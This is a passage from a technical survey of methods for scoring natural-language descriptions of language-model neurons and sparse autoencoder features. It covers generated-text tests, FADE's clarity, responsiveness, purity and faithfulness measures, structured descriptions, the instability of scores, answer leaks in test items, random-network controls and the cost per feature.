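### What a failed text means

When a feature does not activate on a text written from its description, EleutherAI and He et al. mostly attribute the failure to the description. Tian et al., whose texts come from examples, mostly treat a failure to activate as a fault in the feature. Both are reasonable defaults, but either can be wrong.

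One feature in *FADE* is active on the idiom "under someone's belt", as in "she has ten years of experience under her belt", but its description is just "belt". A model that writes from this description will produce texts about leather and buckles, and the feature will correctly stay off, so the failures are due to the description. A model given the activating examples would probably use the idiom every time, and the feature would be active.

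Conversely, texts written from a description can reveal misses that texts written from examples can't. The imagined Golden Gate Bridge feature misses indirect references but still gets a perfect score on texts written from its examples. Given the description "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", a model could write about "the big red bridge in San Francisco", which would expose the gap. Such misses may partly explain why adding descriptions lowered the activation rate in Tian and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

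Texts based on examples test whether a feature responds consistently to similar texts, while texts based on a description test whether it responds as someone who had read only the description would expect. The second test is the one that matters to an operator who picks a "harmful requests" feature from a list.

The description seems to be at fault much more often than the feature. He et al. tested Neuronpedia's standard descriptions, written by GPT-4o mini, on 300 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and 51% of the descriptions failed the input test. Activations on the neutral sentences were close to zero on average, so a failure usually meant that none of the five sentences written to activate the feature had done so. De Schamphelaere et al. had a model write eight texts per feature from examples instead of a description, and all eight failed for only 4.7% of features. They used a different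 language model and SAE, and eight texts give a feature more chances than five, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A researcher can check a feature by running both tests. If the feature is active on texts written from its examples but not on those written from its description, the researcher can rewrite the description. If more careful wording fixes the problem, the fault was in the original description. If the only wording that works is much narrower than the intended use, the feature is reliable but unsuitable for that use.

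### Early descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) carried out the first thorough check of automatic descriptions and found serious problems. They sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from the roughly 0.6% whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence. They then searched a large corpus for passages on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted, and 50% of the text that activated them fitted. (Huang, Geiger and colleagues call these figures precision and recall respectively, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. In the sense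 used above, 0.64 is the sensitivity and 0.50 is the precision.)

One description was "days of the week". The neuron was active on a sentence about Wednesday evening but not on one about Thursday, and it was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A description with these errors can still get a high simulation score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with a description that covers both 2000 and 2001. The description is wrong for half of the years it covers, but simulation can detect this only if "2001" appears in one of the test excerpts. The strongly activating excerpts will all be about 2000. If one random excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

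They also tested whether the neurons influence the model's output. Their example prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which the model should continue with 2024. A tester runs the model on this prompt but replaces some neurons' activations with the values they have when the year in the prompt is 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should output 2001.

They made such swaps in tasks that involved numbers, verbs, times or places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They chose the neurons whose descriptions matched the concept and had the highest scores. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Numbers were the only exception, and even there they had far less effect than neurons chosen by their activity on relevant words. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

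The descriptions could be right despite the missing effect. If a network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, each one can respond to the concept but have little influence alone. The comparison with neurons chosen by their activity is a bigger problem for the descriptions, because it shows that choosing neurons by their descriptions missed more influential ones.

### What has improved since

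Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token.

Methods for writing the descriptions have also improved. In 2023, Bills and colleagues found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on how the neuron responded. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automate this process more fully in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. Their agent proposes competing descriptions, tests them on specially written prompts and refines them. The resulting descriptions are better than those written in one attempt.

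He and colleagues train a model to write better descriptions. The model receives a feature's direction instead of examples, and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes six descriptions of each feature. Another model writes four texts from each description, and training favours the descriptions whose texts activate the feature most strongly. The table gives results for the same 300 features of Llama 3.1 8B.

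| Source of descriptions | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neuronpedia's standard descriptions | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

Most of the gain in generative accuracy came from using a stronger model to write the descriptions, and the special training added only a few points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so current models may do even better.

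The training could also make descriptions too narrow. It rewards the strongest activation among four texts, so a description of the best trigger does well even if it leaves out everything else the feature responds to. For one feature, SAEExplainer's description lists particular files and classes in the programming language Dart. A text written from it activated the feature at 135.5, while the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia is 80.6. This is good evidence that the description includes a trigger, but not that it covers the feature's ordinary activations. He and colleagues found that when the model had more candidate descriptions to choose from during training, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell, which they attribute to narrower descriptions.

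A small human test is more reassuring. Three people used the descriptions to decide which of two similar texts activated a feature. On average, they got 43.7 out of 50 right with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 25 for guessing. But the activating texts all activated the feature strongly, so a description that missed weaker activations would not have scored lower.

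The output score bears on the causal question that Huang, Geiger and colleagues raised. The researchers raise the feature's activation while the model writes, and do the same with two random features. A judge then picks the set of texts that matches the description, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Even the standard descriptions scored 69.3%, so many of these features can influence what the model writes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues had not found such an influence for single GPT-2 neurons. However, raising a feature to an unusually high value doesn't show that the model relies on it at normal values, which is what swapping activations was meant to test.

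### Separating bad descriptions from bad features

A single score can't show whether a description is inaccurate or the feature has no clear pattern to describe. *FADE* offers the best solution so far. It combines clarity with three other measures, and the four scores together give a good indication of what has gone wrong.

**Responsiveness** uses real sentences instead of generated ones. The researchers take the 50 sentences that activate the feature most strongly and 450 that activate it less. GPT-4o mini rates each sentence as expressing the described concept clearly, partly or not at all. The researchers drop the partial cases, then use the clarity formula to compare activations on sentences with and without the concept.

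**Purity** measures whether the feature's strong activations are reserved for the concept. The researchers rank the same sentences by activation and compute the average precision,

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall when only sentences above cut-off $j$ count as active. Suppose 3 of 100 sentences express the concept and they rank 2nd, 4th and 6th. Precision is one half each time recall rises, so purity is 0.5. Responsiveness is 0.96, because the three sentences still rank above nearly all the others. A feature that responds equally to two unrelated things can therefore have high responsiveness for either of them, but not high purity.

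**Faithfulness** measures the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers set the feature to several different strengths while the model continues 50 ordinary texts, and GPT-4o mini rates whether the continuations express the concept. The score is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, where $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength. If the share never rises, the score is 0. An increase from 2% to 20%, for example, gives 0.18.

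The "belt" feature has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. Sentences that strongly activate it do contain the word "belt", so the description matches the data, but it isn't specific enough to use for writing new activating sentences. A feature described as responding to the token "self" in object-oriented programming has the same problem. Its responsiveness is 0.93 and its purity is 0.81, but its clarity is low because it activates on only some uses of "self". Both features have a reasonably clear pattern, and more precise descriptions should raise their clarity.

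Low purity with good scores on the other measures suggests that a feature responds to several things. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had a description about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The description had a simulation score of 0.77 and good clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was close to zero. Puri and colleagues found that the neuron also responds to "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code. The simulation score did not reveal these other responses, and other neurons had the same problem. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, but worse purity.

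Low purity does not prove that a feature is bad, because the description may cover only part of a coherent pattern, as "dog" does for a feature that responds to pets. Conversely, a description that lists several unrelated triggers can score well on all four measures. Puri and colleagues stress that they evaluate the match between a description and a feature, not the feature alone. High scores show that a good description exists, but low scores can mean that nobody has found one yet.

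Sometimes a description is wrong because of the data. Puri and colleagues split their corpus into sentences, which removed the line breaks. A feature that responds to line breaks therefore had no real activating examples, and the model described it as responding to mathematical expressions. Low scores for such a description don't measure how consistently the feature responds to line breaks.

A feature can also score high on responsiveness despite low sensitivity. In the first section's worked table, the feature is active on 40 of 100 relevant passages and on 10 others. A sample of all 50 active passages and 450 random inactive ones would include only about 3 of the 60 relevant passages on which the feature is inactive. The feature would then seem to be active on about 94% of relevant passages, and its responsiveness would be around 0.91. Over all 10,000 passages, the same formula gives 0.40.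 Of the four measures, only clarity starts from relevant texts without first selecting for activity, so it is the most likely to reveal relevant texts that the feature misses.

With Puri and colleagues' own descriptions, average clarity fell from 0.57 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features to 0.46 for one with about 65,000. They think features in larger dictionaries are narrower, so a slightly inaccurate description is more likely to miss them. But Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs had lower sensitivity even without descriptions, so the features may be partly responsible. The quality of the descriptions certainly matters too, since clarity with Neuronpedia's descriptions was only 0.43 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. Changing the descriptions therefore made a bigger difference than changing the width. Scoring the same features on texts written from examples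 would show how much of the decline remains without descriptions.

### Descriptions in a structured language

Some of the trouble comes from the vagueness of ordinary language. Huang, Geiger and colleagues cite a neuron described as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It's unclear whether this includes question marks. The football description in the detection prompt has the same form, and more than 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is at least as vague. Huang and colleagues suggest replacing free prose with something closer to a programming language.

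Boggust and colleagues developed such a language after looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia. A semantic regex, named after the patterns that programmers use to search text, has three basic elements:

- `[:symbol bridge:]` matches the exact string "bridge".
- `[:lexeme bridge:]` also matches other forms of the word, such as "bridges" and "bridged".
- `[:field bridge:]` matches words and phrases with a related meaning, such as "viaduct".

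Writers can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict a pattern to a context. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a politician's surname after a title. The feature in EleutherAI's example would be written as `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`, which explicitly includes "won't stop".

To compare this language with prose, Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe 100 features per layer from three SAEs in both forms. They report that the structured descriptions were about as accurate as prose. Their statistical tests showed that the structured descriptions were no worse on clarity for all three SAEs. The evidence is weaker for detection and responsiveness, where the tests showed this for only one SAE each. The structured descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one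 style of prose and 55 for another, so asking for shorter prose also achieves much of the reduction in length.

The greater benefit for testing is that part of the description no longer needs interpretation. A simple program can check whether a generated text contains "won't stop", which rules out the possibility that a feature stayed off because the text didn't fit its description. Fields still need a judge, since people can disagree about whether "mayor" is a political title. GPT-4o mini also writes each semantic regex from the feature's ten strongest examples, so the regex can miss the same weaker activations as a prose description.

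But a semantic regex has to specify some things that prose can leave ambiguous. "References to the Golden Gate Bridge" could mean the name alone or any mention of the bridge, whereas a semantic regex has to use a symbol for the first or a field for the second. A tester could write both versions and generate texts from each. If the feature is active on the texts for the symbol but not on indirect references from the field, the symbol is the correct description, and the tester has also found texts that the feature misses.

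## How stable the scores are and what can inflate them

Researchers usually score a description once, using one corpus, one sample of passages and one model to write the description. If a different sample would have produced a very different score, the score is a poor measure of how well the description fits the feature. A score can also be stable but too high if something other than the description's accuracy helped the judge.

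### Scoring the same features again

To find out how much these choices matter, van der Ben and colleagues scored up to about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. In each experiment they changed one thing and kept the rest fixed:

- the corpus, which was one of two collections of general text, Wikipedia or computer code;
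- the draw, meaning which ten passages they took from the 100 with the strongest activation;
- the model that wrote the description, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording of the description, which they had a model paraphrase three times.

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

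$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between features and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If these are 0.04 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.8. If repeated scores of one feature differ as much as the scores of different features, the ICC is about zero, and an estimate can be slightly negative. The table gives the values for Pythia-160M. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor.

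| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Draw | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Describing model | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |

Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation score, but with a new draw of passages, the old score was useless for predicting the new one. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The passages used for scoring probably caused that spread, since the descriptions barely differed.

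The ten features with the highest simulation scores also changed from one draw to the next. The top tens from two draws shared no more features than two random selections of ten from the 239 would, which is 0.4 on average. By contrast, about nine of the top ten features for detection remained there when only the wording changed.

Van der Ben and colleagues also divided the variance between these choices and the type of SAE. The draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M according to the paper's text, but 50% according to its table. In the table, the type of SAE accounts for 3% or less, except for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounts for 15%. They conclude that two papers may report different scores for two SAEs because their pipelines differ. That seems right, though they compared only three types of SAE, and the type might have mattered more if they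 had included a worse one.

The draw of passages may also have mattered more here than usual. The corpus had only 320,000 tokens, and just 143 of the 258 active Pythia features had at least ten activating passages in it. The other 115 had fewer than ten, so they can't have had a pool of 100 to draw from.

The mean simulation score also rose and fell together on the two models. Over the five draws, it was 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124 on Pythia-160M, and 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128 on Apertus-8B. With 239 features, chance should move the mean by only about 0.02, and the means of two unrelated models shouldn't move together. Perhaps each draw used one random seed for all features, so that it took passages of the same rank from every pool. By a rough calculation, these shared shifts would have lowered the ICC to about 0.5 even if the features had kept exactly the same order.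 The shifts can't explain why the order changed, so much of the instability is real.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

### Why two studies disagree about fuzzing

Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every change they made. But Paulo and Belrose found that fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with people's intruder scores (0.69 in their preprint, which covered 56 features). Both findings can't hold for the same measurement. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, random noise limits the expected correlation between them to

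$$r \le \sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

Even if the human scores were perfectly reliable, fuzzing scores would need a reliability of at least 0.59 to correlate with them at 0.77. If the reliability of fuzzing were 0.24, the table's value for rewording, the expected correlation would be at most 0.49.

The most likely explanation for the low ICC is that fuzzing didn't work well in van der Ben and colleagues' pipeline. The average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, and guessing would score 0.5. When nearly all features score close to chance, their scores barely differ, so even a little noise gives a low ICC. The individual fuzzing scores they report are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests that one changed verdict could move a feature past many others in the ranking. By contrast, Paulo and Belrose gave their judge 100 prompts per feature. The low ICC is a good reason to distrust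 short fuzzing tests with scores near 0.5, but only weak evidence against fuzzing in general.

However, the agreement with human scores may make fuzzing look slightly better than it is, because some of that agreement could come from marking tokens. Fuzzing and intruder detection both mark tokens, but detection doesn't, and its correlation with the human scores in the preprint was only 0.50.

### Test items that give away the answer

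A judge can learn a lot from the marks on a passage. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen looks for simple rules that pass a test without using the description or the text. Most of the data comes from fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for features of GPT-2 small. In each run, a judge saw 20 activating and five non-activating passages, each 17 tokens long and marked.

The software that prepared these passages marked tokens differently in activating and non-activating passages. In an activating passage, it marked every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In a non-activating passage, it marked random tokens. The number it marked was the average number of active tokens per activating passage, rounded up. For example, if each activating passage has three active tokens, with values of 10, 2 and 1, only the first gets a mark, but every non-activating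 passage gets three marks. On average, non-activating passages had 3.6 marks and activating ones had 1.9.

So a judge could do very well just by counting. Chen's rule answers "yes" unless a passage has the number of marks that the software gives to non-activating passages. Over 500 features, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same items. This rule has to know the number in advance. Another rule works it out from the unlabelled marks in a run, and it scored 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models scored 0.844. (Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a version of the software that also reproduces the stored order of the passages.)

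Other pipelines have similar problems:

- EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in a non-activating passage, the 25th of 32 tokens. It marks that position in only 4.3% of activating passages, so a rule that checks this one token scores 0.978.
- Neuronpedia cuts its activating passages so that the strongest token is usually in the middle. A simulator that always predicted activity on the ninth of 17 tokens, and nowhere else, would get an average correlation of 0.732 with the true values.
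- OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL neurons list the five strongest passages first. Predicting activity on those five, and nowhere else, gives a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it can't have used it.

Judges don't necessarily use a shortcut that is available. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, so it may have used the position of the marks. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 3.6 points and could be chance. Neither model seems to have counted marks. Chen also gave the non-activating passages the same patterns of marks as the activating ones, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499, no better than guessing. Llama's score, 0.861 on the original items, changed by only 0.001. Llama's accuracy therefore seems to have come from reading the passages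 and the description.

Comparisons between features may still be valid when a shortcut raises the scores. If every feature's items contain the same clue, all the scores rise by about the same amount and their order stays the same. Chen tested this on 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on passages cut at random positions, and Chen found no evidence that the clue changed the order. But the test was weak, since it also failed to detect a clue that Chen planted in the items of half the features, in all 200 trials.

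Comparing two dictionaries is more informative. In a published result, a Gemma Scope SAE with a width of 131,000 had a fuzzing score 0.03 higher than one with a width of 16,000. When Chen removed the clues from the marks, this gap changed by only 0.004.

Chen proposes reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get on the same items without the description. A score would count as evidence for a description only if the judge beats that rule with the real description and fails to beat it with a description of some other feature. On the randomly cut passages, Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so Jev was clearly using the descriptions.

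This standard is safe but strict. It would rule out Llama's score of 0.861 on the original items, although the same model did equally well once the clues were gone. Matching the marks is better for anyone who can rebuild the items, because no rule that uses only the marks can then beat 0.5 on average. The comparison with the best rule is still useful for old results that nobody can rerun.

### Networks that have learned nothing

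An accurate description can also score highly without showing that the language model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random parameters. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks.

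The high scores depended on the input. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, so that the same word was represented differently each time it occurred. Fuzzing scores then fell to about chance.

This control suggests why random networks score well. A random network still turns the word "bridge" into similar vectors each time, especially in similar contexts. An SAE can find a feature for those vectors, a language model can describe it as "the word bridge", and the description will correctly predict where the feature is active. The score is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the feature reflects something the network learned.

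Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differ in how a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. They measured this spread with entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds to one token and two bits for one that responds equally to four. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract. It was mostly lower in random models and didn't show the same rise. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average auto-interpretability scores can miss the difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

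### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and SAEs with 73,728 features. GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to tell 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. It was right 90% of the time for a normally trained SAE and 87% of the time for one whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

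But directions that stayed "close to random" could still change a lot. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could have aligned a direction with a meaningful one far more closely than chance would.

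The restriction also applied only to the decoder, while the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, trained freely. The relevant control for tests of what a feature responds to is the SAE with a random encoder, which could learn only its thresholds and decoder. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, which is a surprisingly large share for random directions, but a normal SAE scored much higher, with an average of 0.90. The test therefore distinguishes learned activation patterns from random ones, but less sharply than one would like.

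A test on labelled examples was easier to pass. Korznikov and colleagues chose the single feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it, then trained a simple classifier on that feature. At an L0 of 225, the classifier's accuracy was 0.70 for the normal SAE and 0.65 for the one with a random encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They attribute this result to chance matches in a large dictionary. Klotz and colleagues correct for such matches by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE.

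### Measures that do not agree

At least for image models, several imperfect measures don't seem to favour the same SAEs. If they did, a researcher could still have some confidence in the result. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation to SAEs trained on three image models. They had one model caption small patches of each image and another write a description of a feature from the captions and activations. A model then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other patches. They checked this method with a user survey.

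Chiaburu and colleagues compared the new scores with standard measures, including reconstruction error, sparsity and how similar the dictionary's directions are. The standard measures correlated neither with one another nor with the new scores. It isn't very surprising that reconstruction error doesn't track human understanding, since an SAE can rebuild a vector accurately from features that mean nothing to people. In an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

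Noise may also hide some correlations. The adapted score uses only ten images per feature, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random, much like the text simulations that were unstable when the passages changed. Averaging over many features would reduce this noise, but not a shift that affects all of them.

Even measures that use the same descriptions can rank SAEs differently. In van der Ben and colleagues' comparison on Pythia-160M, a plain ReLU SAE scored higher than a Matryoshka SAE on simulation (0.756 to 0.602) but slightly lower on detection (0.658 to 0.678).

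### What dropping the description removes

No published study appears to have repeated van der Ben and colleagues' experiments with tests that need no description, so most conclusions about the stability of those tests are inferences. A test without a description can't vary with the describing model or the wording. In the variance table for Pythia-160M, these two sources together account for 9% of the variance in simulation scores, 14% for purity, 19% for detection and 40% for fuzzing. Dropping the description would therefore remove less than half of the variance, except perhaps for fuzzing. It might remove somewhat more than these figures suggest, because each new draw also led to a new description.

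The score may still depend on which corpus the examples come from. One feature in van der Ben and colleagues' study got a description about infections and bacteria when the examples came from general text, and one about computer viruses when they came from code. A model generating new texts from these examples would presumably write about disease in the first case and software in the second, and the feature might be more sensitive to one topic than the other. Huang and colleagues measured a similar effect for paraphrases, where the choice of texts changed the scores of rare features by about 0.12.

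Which examples are drawn probably affects some tests more than others. Tian and colleagues sample five of their 15 examples, so a new draw from the same corpus changes at most a third of them. But another generating model, or a second attempt by the same one, may pick up a different pattern from the same examples. Intruder detection uses new passages in each trial, so with enough trials its score already averages over many draws.

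Even with a fixed set of examples, a test with ten generated texts per feature could easily fail van der Ben and colleagues' check. Suppose the true sensitivities of a dictionary's features have a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With ten independent texts, sampling error would limit the ICC to about 0.49, just under the threshold. With 40 texts, the limit would be about 0.80. This example is only illustrative, but it suggests that ten texts are too few for ranking individual features.

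### Marks in intruder detection

Shortcuts in how test items are built can inflate scores only if a judge can use them. When a language model writes new texts and the researcher records whether the feature is active, there is no judge to raise the score by counting marks. For this kind of test, the counterpart to Chen's shuffled descriptions is the share of unrelated texts, or of mismatched paraphrases, that activate the feature.

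Intruder detection does have a judge, and the intruder's marks are on random tokens. In Paulo and Belrose's preprint, the number of these marks is the average for the activating passages, rounded down. The rounding gives the judge a small clue, because the intruder tends to have fewer marks. Suppose each of the four activating passages in a trial is equally likely to have one or two marks. A judge who ignored the text and picked the passage with the fewest marks, guessing between ties, would find the intruder 34% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

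The position of the marks could be a much bigger clue. Paulo and Belrose note that some features are active on several adjacent tokens. If a feature is always active on three tokens in a row, the four activating passages each have one unbroken run of marks. Three randomly placed marks in a 32-token passage form such a run 0.6% of the time. A judge could then find nearly every intruder by looking for scattered marks, even if the feature's activations had no pattern in meaning.

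Nobody seems to have measured how much this raises intruder scores. Chen measured the same clue in fuzzing, where accepting only passages with a single run of marks gave a balanced accuracy of 0.924 on GPT-2's features. The clue can't reveal every answer, because it is absent when a feature is active on one token per passage, and people scored below 30% on one feature in seven. But it could make some features look more interpretable than they are.

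A researcher could easily check whether the marks alone give away the intruder by replacing every word with a blank, leaving the marks in place and asking the judge to find the intruder. Accuracy above 20% would have to come from the marks. Copying the pattern of marks from a real activating passage onto the intruder would then remove the clue, as it did in Chen's fuzzing items.

### Random networks without descriptions

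Random networks would probably also score well on some tests that don't use descriptions. If a random network has a feature for the word "bridge", its activating examples all contain that word. A generating model would put "bridge" in each new text, and the feature would probably be active on most of them. A judge would also find the intruder easily, because the other four passages would all have "bridge" marked. The high scores would again be correct, because the feature does respond to the word, but they wouldn't show that the network had learned anything about bridges.

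Paraphrases might separate trained from random networks better, because a feature tied to a word should switch off when a paraphrase replaces that word. Running Huang and colleagues' test on Heap and colleagues' random models would show whether they do. The test would need the control with mismatched paraphrases, because a random network may also have features that are active on nearly every text.

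## Cost per feature and what the user learns

More texts, more trials and repeated draws would make most of these scores more reliable, but they would also take more computation. Finding activating examples requires running a corpus through the language model and the SAE, which can be done once for all the features in a dictionary. Tian and colleagues used 2 million tokens for this, and Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. The SAE can account for much of the computation. For Gemma-2-2b, a dictionary of a million features has 2,304 encoder weights per feature, or 2.3 billion in total, about as many weights as the language model itself has.

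Wide dictionaries also need a larger corpus, because more of their features are rare. A feature that activates once in a million tokens needs about 15 million tokens to yield 15 examples. In Paulo and colleagues' corpus, about 10% of features activated fewer than 200 times in a Gemma SAE with a width of 16,000, compared with 30% at a width of 131,000.

### Tokens per feature

The other costs mostly grow with the number of features. For generated texts, 15 examples of 21 tokens come to 315 tokens, and the instructions, separators and marks add roughly 600. The 11 new texts take 231 tokens if they are as long as the examples, or roughly 350 with separators and marks. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini* page lists a price of 0.40 dollars per million input tokens and 1.60 dollars per million output tokens. For a million features, the cost in dollars is therefore about

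$$900 \times 0.40 + 350 \times 1.60 = 920,$$

or a tenth of a cent per feature. At that price, the texts for Tian and colleagues' whole comparison of 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, which covered about 23,000 features after filtering, would cost 21 dollars.

Each intruder detection prompt contains five 32-token passages, or 160 tokens, and repeats the instructions and some worked examples. If these take about 600 tokens, as they do in Paulo and colleagues' detection prompts, 100 prompts take $100 \times 760 = 76{,}000$ tokens. The 50 prompts per feature that Paulo and Belrose gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take half as many.

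Paulo and colleagues counted the tokens needed to score one description on 100 passages, and simulation needed by far the most. In its more efficient version, the researcher reads the judge's probabilities for each token's rating in a single pass, but the providers of the leading closed models don't give access to these probabilities. With those models, the judge has to write out a prediction for every token.

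The table compares the cost of these tests at the November 2026 price of Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model on Anthropic's *Pricing* page (0.10 dollars per million input tokens and 0.50 per million output tokens). The figures for generated texts and intruder detection are estimates.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Dollars per million features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
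| Generated texts, 10 scored | 900 | 350 | 265 |
| Detection, 100 passages | 17,000 | 240 | 1,820 |
| Fuzzing, 100 passages | 19,600 | 249 | 2,085 |
| Intruder detection, 100 prompts | 76,000 | 500 | 7,850 |
| Simulation from probabilities | 104,900 | 5 | 10,500 |
| Simulation token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | 73,000 |

Detection, fuzzing and simulation also need a description, which adds about 215 dollars per million features if the prompt has 2,000 tokens. (Paulo and colleagues give a figure of 200 dollars for this step with Llama 3.1 70B. That looks too low, because their 40 examples alone contain 1,280 tokens, which would cost over 400 dollars at the price implied by their own table.)

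Generated texts are cheap partly because they provide less evidence, with ten outcomes per feature instead of 100. Four queries per feature would yield 40 texts for about 1,060 dollars per million features, which is still less than detection costs. But Tian and colleagues found that a single query produced more varied texts than several independent queries did, so the 40 texts may provide less than four times as much evidence as the original ten.

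The cheapest model may also not be good enough. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts comparable to those of the full GPT-4.1, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano did poorly. In intruder detection, the smallest judge did barely better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much as Haiku 5.5. Using it for a million features would cost $5,300 for generated texts and $157,000 for intruder detection. Because these requests can wait, they qualify for Anthropic's half-price rate.

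Embedding scoring doesn't use a large language model. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it uses 4,000 tokens per 100 passages and costs about 520 dollars per million features from a commercial provider. A user could also run the 400-million-parameter embedding model locally. Processing 4,000 tokens with this model takes about as much computation as processing 23 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter judge. Paulo and Belrose's version, which needs no description, should cost about the same if it uses as many passages.

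Prices have fallen so far that older estimates are a poor guide. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost 8,500 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about 200,000 dollars for earlier methods. Judging by its price table, the 8,500 dollars covers one description per feature and a test on only five passages. With 100 passages, detection alone would have cost about 76,000 dollars.

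### Tokens per concept

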